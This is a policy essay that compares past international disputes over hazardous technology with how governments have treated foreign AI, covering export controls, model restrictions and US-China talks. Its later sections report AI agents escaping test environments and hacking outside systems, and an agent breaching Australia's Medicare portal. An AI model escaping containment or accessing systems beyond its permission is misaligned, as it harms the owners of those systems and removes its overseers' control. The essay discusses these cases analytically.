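A similar dispute between friendly neighbors ended in compromise. In 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings to oppose a new Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, and some Austrian politicians threatened to veto Czech membership of the EU. The two governments agreed on safety improvements and information sharing, and the plant still runs.

### Lithuania's campaign against Astravets

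Lithuania, which had closed its own reactors under pressure, soon objected to a nuclear plant in Belarus. The Russian state corporation Rosatom was building it at Astravets, about 50 kilometers from the Lithuanian capital. In 2016 workers dropped a reactor vessel weighing more than 300 tons, and the authorities acknowledged it only after reports had leaked. According to the Seimas, Lithuania's parliament, its speaker, Viktoras Pranckietis, complained that Belarus had chosen the site before assessing the environmental effects on its neighbors.

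In April 2017 Lithuania's parliament created a procedure for judging nuclear plants in non-EU countries within 100 kilometers of the border, according to FAOLEX's *Law No. XIII-306*. On June 15 it passed a second law naming Belarus's Astravets plant as a threat to national security, the environment and public health. Lithuania Tribune's *Parliament declares Belarus' N-plant a threat to national security* reports 104 votes in favor. The second law fulfills premise 3 for a technology that might go wrong abroad.

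The measures that followed were mild. A German member of the European Parliament pointed out that the European Commission had no power over events in Belarus (Lithuania Tribune, *Lithuania's law to help draw Brussels' attention to Belarus' N-plant problem*). Lithuania therefore tried to deprive the plant of customers. The Seimas asked neighboring parliaments to refuse its electricity, and the foreign minister, Linas Linkevičius, argued that such refusals would essentially destroy the project's economic case (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Seimas decision shows Lithuania's firm position concerning the Astravets NPP*). In December 2019, with the plant almost complete, the Seimas voted 105 to none to deny licenses to anyone importing its power (The Baltic Times, *Lithuania to bar market access for importers of electricity from Belarus N-plant*, 2019). Lithuania also prepared for an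 accident by buying iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine.

Belarus finished the plant anyway. The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020, and Lithuania stopped trading power with Belarus the same day. Both reactors were in commercial operation by the end of 2023. Belarus could use the electricity at home in place of Russian gas, so losing export customers did not stop the project. In February 2025, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia disconnected from the electricity grid they had shared with Russia and Belarus.

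It is hard to say how much of the campaign came from fear of an accident. Pranckietis called Astravets a geopolitical project, and the Seimas warned in its appeal to neighboring states that energy insecurity kept the Baltic states in Russia's sphere of influence, according to L24's *The Seimas calls on the neighbouring states to deny access to electricity*. The 2017 procedure could cover only territory in Belarus and Russia. That is consistent with a concern about safety, since EU members already share nuclear safety rules. But Lithuania's opposition did not soften in 2018, when European regulators gave the plant a broadly positive review with a list of recommended improvements. A government that feared only an accident might have been somewhat reassured by the review, although the plant would still be close to Vilnius even with the improvements.

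### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was far more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout reached nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese shops put up posters promising that they sold no radioactive fish, but customers stayed away and fishermen lost their livelihoods, according to a legal study from AALCO, an organization of Asian and African governments.

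Alarm soon spread in the countries doing the testing. Scientists found radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Baby Tooth Survey found a marked rise in strontium-90 in children born after large-scale testing began, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The body absorbs strontium-90 into bones and teeth as it does calcium.

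The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years from late 1958. Talks on a permanent ban stalled because Washington insisted on inspections and Moscow wanted to sign a treaty before discussing them, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. The treaty they signed in August 1963 avoided the dispute by banning only tests that other countries could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. States could still test underground if the debris stayed within their borders.

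Historians quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation call the treaty a direct response to public and scientific concern about environmental damage. The foundation also stresses the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which made Kennedy much keener on arms control. Papers published by the National Security Archive show that American negotiators were also thinking about world opinion, allies, the Soviet weapons program and the spread of nuclear weapons. Concern about fallout probably explains which tests the treaty banned better than it explains why the three governments signed in 1963.

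The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, but it held the later ones underground.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

France did not sign the treaty. In the mid-1960s it moved its tests from the Sahara to the Pacific, mainly to Mururoa Atoll, and kept exploding bombs in the atmosphere.

On May 9, 1973, Australia and New Zealand each sued France over its nuclear tests, according to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*. France said the court had no jurisdiction and stayed away from the hearings. In June, the court voted eight to six to tell France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the case continued, and made a similar order for New Zealand. The evidence of harm was modest. The judges found only that they could not exclude irreparable damage, according to the court's summary.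 A UN scientific committee had found that the tests added little to radiation doses in the southern hemisphere.

France ignored the orders. New Zealand responded by stationing two frigates in turn outside the test area in protest, with a cabinet minister aboard, according to NZHistory's *HMNZS Otago sails for Mururoa test zone*. The ships did not try to stop the explosions. In 1974, after 41 atmospheric tests at Mururoa, France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, decided to move future tests underground. The court then dismissed both cases because the two countries had got what they asked for.

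NZHistory's *World Court condemns French nuclear tests* credits international pressure with forcing France to move its tests underground. The pressure succeeded partly because France had already tested bombs underground in Algeria, so it could end the fallout without giving up its weapons program. When New Zealand went back to court in 1995 over underground tests, the judges rejected its request. France ended testing the following year.

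Neither Australia nor New Zealand feared that France would dominate them, so their case against France is unusually clear evidence of governments trying to stop a foreign activity because of its physical dangers. Australia was not entirely consistent, though, because it had allowed Britain to test atomic bombs on Australian soil in the 1950s. One of the dissenting judges held this against it.

Fallout is also an imperfect model for an AI accident, because every atmospheric nuclear test produced some and scientists in other countries could measure it. A government that fears losing control of AI cannot measure the damage until it is too late to object.

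### Pathogen research in China and other countries

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other microbe in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist vaccines. Supporters think it can help with vaccines and treatments. Critics say an accident could harm people around the world, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

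In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern (e.g., China)" and in any other country with inadequate oversight. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), warned that such research could cause widespread deaths and damage national security. It criticized the Biden administration for funding research in countries where nobody could reasonably expect safety rules to be enforced. The US government gave the risk of foreign accidents as its reason for acting, much as premise 3 requires.

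The evidence that such accidents have spread across borders is contested. Trump's order cites COVID-19 as proof of the danger, but Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* calls the theory that the virus came from a laboratory unsupported. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 is stronger evidence. It was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

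The administration missed its deadline for detailed rules and published them only in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad, and calls on other countries to stop such research. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. Privately funded American work remains legal, because stopping it would require new legislation.

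The domestic ban is good evidence that officials feared accidents, since a government that only wanted to hamper China would have exempted its own laboratories. But rivalry also shaped the policy, which bars funding for all life sciences research in countries of concern, however safe. In other countries, officials are to judge the risk of each project. An American agency could therefore fund a harmless study of crop diseases in Brazil but not in China.

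Withdrawing funding is a weak way to stop a foreign laboratory. The Chinese government can pay for the research itself, and an American agency that stops funding a laboratory can no longer demand safety records as a condition of the grant.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create one.

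Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections across a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not think safeguards would solve the problem. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and someone else could easily remove the dependence.

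Adamala and colleagues recommended that governments and funders prohibit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or set of proteins. They would not restrict other work on mirror molecules, because it may lead to long-lasting drugs.

Some of the people calling for restraint had wanted to build mirror organisms. Kate Adamala once worked toward creating mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Builders' interest in their own survival can therefore be enough to stop a project, at least when they accept the evidence. Stopping was also easier because Adamala and her colleagues saw few benefits from mirror bacteria that safer methods could not provide.

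Governments have begun to act on the warning about mirror life. The American policy of July 2026 treats creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies cannot fund it. It is too early to call this a success, because mirror life may be 10 to 30 years away (Glickstein, 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*). A panel covered by the Pandora Report (2026) said that nobody was actively trying to build a mirror organism, but that researchers were working on components such as mirror ribosomes, which would make its proteins.

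*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), recommends something close to the opposite of racing. It proposes that Washington work with China from the start and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. Kalra and colleagues warn that an effort limited to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. A government can make such a promise without putting itself at a disadvantage when the technology would be useless or harmful to whoever built it. However, they worry that somebody might mistake mirror life for a weapon they could control.

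Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could affect countries that never agreed to it. In January 2023 Mexico said it would ban experiments after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulfur dioxide there. The company moved its launches to the United States. Mexico was regulating activity on its own territory, so its response is weak evidence of whether it would try to stop a project abroad.

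### How the cases compare

| Case | Hazard | Evidence of harm across borders | Instrument | Did the activity stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Kozloduy and Bohunice | Reactor accident | Chernobyl's fallout | Condition of EU membership, with aid | Yes, all eight reactors closed |
| Astravets | Reactor accident near Vilnius | Chernobyl's fallout, but no accident at this plant | Threat law and refusal to buy electricity | No |
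| American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests | Fallout | Japanese fishermen fell ill in 1954 | Treaty | Testing moved underground |
| French atmospheric tests | Fallout | Small measured doses | Lawsuits and protests | Testing moved underground |
| Pathogen research in countries of concern | Laboratory leak | Disputed | Withdrawal of US funding | No evidence that it has |
| Mirror bacteria | Infections that nobody can contain | None, since none exist | Scientists' appeal and US funding ban | No known attempt to build one |

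Among these cases, only the EU got other countries to close working nuclear reactors, and it was offering membership, which their governments badly wanted. The nuclear powers ended atmospheric tests when they could develop the same weapons by testing underground. Belarus wanted its nuclear plant and had no equally attractive alternative, so it went ahead despite Lithuania's objections.

### Why governments did not use force

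The harm was usually too small to justify a war. Even Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, did far less damage to neighboring countries than a war would have. The same would be true of a loss of control of AI that did limited damage, but not of an escaped superintelligence that might kill everyone. The peaceful outcomes therefore can't show how a government would respond to a danger on that scale. Mirror bacteria might be that dangerous, but no government has yet had to decide what to do about a foreign project to build them.

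Force could also have caused the accident it was meant to prevent. Bombing a running reactor can scatter radioactive material, and bombing a laboratory might release a virus. This risk does not explain why Lithuania did not attack Astravets during construction, when it held no fuel. It would also do little to deter an attack on an AI project, because wrecking a data center does not release anything comparable. If anything, that makes force more tempting against AI than against a reactor.

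Alliances and military strength mattered too. France was a friendly country with nuclear weapons, and Belarus had Russia's protection. Alliance ties would probably still restrain Britain or Japan if an American company were building a superintelligence. The United States and China are not allies, so restraint between them would have to come from fear of each other's nuclear weapons.

Concern for its own safety does not reliably stop a state from building hazardous technology. That concern helped end atmospheric nuclear testing, because American children were also absorbing strontium-90 from the fallout. But Belarus, which received some of Chernobyl's heaviest fallout, later built a nuclear plant, trusting that a modern design was safe. The builder of a superintelligence could be just as confident that its design was safe, and the rewards would be far greater.

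Governments could try law and money before force. Both would be useful against a small country that hosted a superintelligence project and depended on imported chips, foreign markets or a powerful ally. The United States and China are much harder to pressure or buy off. A substitute like underground testing might do more to persuade them, and Tegmark proposes controllable "tool AI" as one. It could satisfy a government that wanted new medicines and economic growth, but not one that wanted superintelligence to overpower its rivals.

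## What governments have done about foreign AI so far

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips from reaching China. American agencies publish their reasons for such rules, so anyone can check whether officials cited fear of an AI accident.

### Chips and chipmaking tools

The first rule was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. It required a license to send China the most advanced chips, computers containing them, or certain chipmaking tools, and the bureau would refuse most applications. Americans also needed a license to help Chinese factories make such chips.

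The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It also mentioned China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. These concerns are all about AI that does what its Chinese operators want. In the background section, where it gives its reasons, the bureau does not mention that the operators might lose control of the AI.

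The bureau has changed the controls many times since then. The main steps were these:

| Date | Measure | Target | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | China | Weapons, military AI and surveillance | Chinese companies could no longer legally buy the best chips |
| October 2023 | Wider limits on chips | More countries, and companies based in them wherever they operate | Countries of concern that the first rule had missed | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply |
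| January 2025 | Worldwide licenses for chips and some AI models | All countries, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners | Misuse, diversion to rivals and American leadership | Almost none, because the next administration dropped it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | China and Macau | American technological superiority | China gained a possible legal route to better chips |
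| November 2026 | Licenses for chips in data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and for chip sales to five more countries | China and possible intermediaries | Evasion of the earlier rules | Too early to tell |

In the last days of the Biden administration, officials came closest to citing fear of an accident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is mostly about malicious people who might use AI to build weapons or hack computers. But it also quotes a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI lacked sufficient protections. The bureau added that spreading the technology gradually would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards.

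The exceptions suggest that this concern had little influence. Companies from the 18 favored places could buy the best chips without a license if they certified, roughly, that they would not transfer the chips to companies from elsewhere or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. They did not have to explain how they would keep control of the AI they trained themselves. The bureau also exempted models that had been published for anyone to download, although a careless user could lose control of such a model as easily as a careless company could.

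The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It had banned sales of the H20 chip to China that April, but reversed the ban in the summer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell China a better chip, the H200.

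The conditions for selling the H200 to China show that officials were worried about China's computing capabilities, which the bureau said it wanted to keep from exceeding those of the United States. A seller may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. The bureau's summary of the conditions does not mention asking what the buyer plans to train or how it would contain the result, which a government that feared a Chinese accident would also want to know.

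The November 2026 US rule goes furthest toward stopping foreign companies from developing AI. Chinese-owned companies outside China already needed a license to buy advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters in May. But they could still rent time on other companies' chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule covers data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are likely to pass chips on.

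The Bureau of Industry and Security says new restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train "advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", but a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term for AI in general (Arnold & Porter, November 2026, *What's In A Name?*), so the wording does not show that the bureau is acting on the five-premise argument. The bureau's stated reason, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is that companies should not be able to get around existing controls by renting. Johnson also sees growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons, both forms of misuse.

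It is hard to measure how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, and a shortage of chips is one likely reason. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. But the essay argues against the controls, noting that Chinese companies built advanced models anyway, that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that Japan and the Netherlands joined the effort unwillingly.

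Officials may have reasons beyond those they have published. According to The Cairo Review, the idea of controlling AI through chips first became popular among researchers who wanted to make advanced AI safe, and officials and think tanks later directed it at China. Several people who shaped the Biden administration's controls came from a research center whose major donor also funded work on risks from AI. Concern about AI safety may therefore have helped create the method, but this doesn't show that it motivated the officials who adopted it. Even the early researchers, by that account, focused largely on misuse. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a simpler reason in September 2022, when he said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

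### Controls on the models themselves

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments also began to restrict exports of finished AI models. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly so it could examine the models' hacking abilities. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

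Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it had to withdraw the models everywhere (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The models returned on July 1, according to Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (2026).

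The government did not publish the order, so its reasons are uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the order cited "national security authorities". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the order to security fears. Others suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wondered whether the White House was using the law to punish the company, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*.

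The order is poor evidence that the government feared losing control of AI. A model that might escape is dangerous no matter who is using it, but the order applied only to foreigners. That makes more sense if officials worried about what foreigners would do with a model that obeyed them.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law because it applied to people who merely used a model. Biden's 2025 framework would have created a category of controls for AI models, but the Trump administration had rescinded it, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

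The administration soon began to influence other companies. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organizations. Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. In August the administration completed its framework for reviewing models but did not release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

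Conner notes that nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, those governments could become more afraid of an accident, because they would have less chance to test American models and so more reason to assume the worst about them.

China has proposed similar controls. On October 16 its commerce ministry published a draft that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through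 open-source releases or papers. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

These measures restrict what leaves the country but don't stop a rival's own work. Without American models, Chinese engineers still have their own chips, data and ideas. They lose a useful tool and the chance to train their models on the answers of better ones, so the American restrictions may slow them somewhat. Chip controls affect a rival's research more directly, because engineers need chips to train any large model. Neither kind of model control would make an accident in the exporting country less likely, since the company could go on developing the same AI at home.

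### Accidents that crossed borders

In June 2026 an agent operated by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

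This is close to what premise 2 describes, though on a small scale, because an American company's AI caused unintended harm in another country. By November the Australian government was planning to regulate AI more strictly. There is no public sign that it asked Washington to stop OpenAI's research or considered interfering with the research itself. Australia depends on the United States for its defense, so it had strong reasons not to do either.

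The three-month delay also matters because a government can't respond to an accident it doesn't know about. And if its own investigators had found the breach first, they might have mistaken it for spying, the kind of confusion that worried players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise.

The European Union has gone further than Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked the companies how they test and contain their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026).

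Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Lithuania similarly refused to buy electricity from Astravets, a Belarusian power plant, but Europe is a much more important customer for AI companies than Lithuania was for the plant.

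However, losing European customers would not force an American company to stop developing AI. The law may also offer the least protection during testing, when an accident is most likely. The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. If so, a company could keep a dangerous model off the European market and continue training it in the United States without breaking European rules.

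Even so, the Commission's inquiries are the clearest example so far of officials acting because foreign companies had lost control of their AI. European governments do worry about depending on American technology, but fear of American dominance does not obviously explain questions about how a laboratory contains its agents. The Commission asked for information and prepared to use its ordinary regulatory powers. Johnson reported that California sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer. The lawsuit gives foreign governments some hope that American courts will deal with the problem.

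### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks while continuing to compete. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help if an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, but only if the government responsible knew what had happened and would admit it.

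Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

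The two accounts are compatible but vague. "Human control" could mean that companies must be able to shut down their AI systems, or only that a person must approve the use of a weapon. If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it concerns military use more than an escaped superintelligence. Neither account describes any commitment by a laboratory to slow down or let the other country inspect its work.

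The new chip rule came out the same week as Trump's visit to China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over selling advanced chips abroad and that officials were preparing for a Chinese response. The chip rule and the talks were separate responses to different problems. Washington restricted chips to keep its technological lead and used diplomacy to discuss guardrails and incidents. This resembles RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, where the players who worried most about safety wanted an understanding with China.

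### Attacks on data centers

Iran's wartime strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 are the clearest case of a state attacking the kind of facilities AI runs on. Iran's Fars news agency linked the strike in Bahrain to such centers' support for the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The data centers provided cloud computing to ordinary businesses and other customers. Iran did not claim that anyone there was about to build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

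The strikes show that at least one government is willing to hit a large American company's data centers during a war, and that such buildings are vulnerable to attack. They provide little evidence about whether a government would attack data centers in peacetime to stop an AI project. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to weigh the risk of starting one, and the neighboring countries it struck had no nuclear weapons.

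No government has publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's AI development, and no such case is well documented. But sabotage is easier to hide than a missile strike, because a saboteur might make the damage look like a technical fault, as the makers of Stuxnet did. Minor cyberattacks on AI companies could have taken place without anyone recognizing their purpose.

Still, a major campaign would be hard to hide, and the conditions that some forecasters expect to provoke one have begun to appear. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading American laboratories. Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence recursion. The Cairo Review predicted that neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other reach AGI first without responding, and warned of cyber or physical attacks on data centers. So far China's visible responses have been export controls,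 official criticism and efforts to build its own chips. Chinese leaders may not think a recursion has begun, or they may expect to catch up.

### Whether the danger is large enough yet

On the public record, fear of an accident has had little effect on how governments treat foreign AI. Someone who accepts the five-premise argument can reply that nothing has tested it yet, because it is about AI that could do catastrophic harm in other countries, and the Medicare breach was minor. A government would be foolish to risk a war over a data breach, so we can't infer from its restraint how it would treat an uncontrolled superintelligence.

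This is a good defense of the prediction that governments might eventually use force, but it works less well for milder forms of blocking, which do not require a large or immediate danger. In October 2022 the United States restricted chip exports to China, partly because of what China might do with the chips later. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and few officials anywhere were paying attention to superintelligence. Governments were therefore willing to act early, at considerable cost to their own companies, when they feared a rival's strength.

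Governments have not shown similar foresight about accidents, even when acting on it would have taken little effort. For example, the conditions for selling the H200 chip included none on safety. A safety condition might have been difficult to enforce, and officials may have thought it pointless, but its absence is still some evidence about their priorities.

Nobody has yet seen how a powerful state reacts to harm within its borders from an AI system that a rival has lost control of, which is a reason to be cautious about the record. The governments that have had to deal with foreign AI accidents are friendly to the United States and would find it hard to stop an American company. The United States is much more willing to obstruct foreign AI, but no Chinese AI accident is publicly known to have done serious damage in the country.

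A less dramatic test may come from Europe. If the European Commission kept a model off the market until its developer showed that it could contain its agents, a foreign government would be restricting AI because of an accident. Fear of a military rival could not explain the restriction, because it would apply to companies from an allied country.
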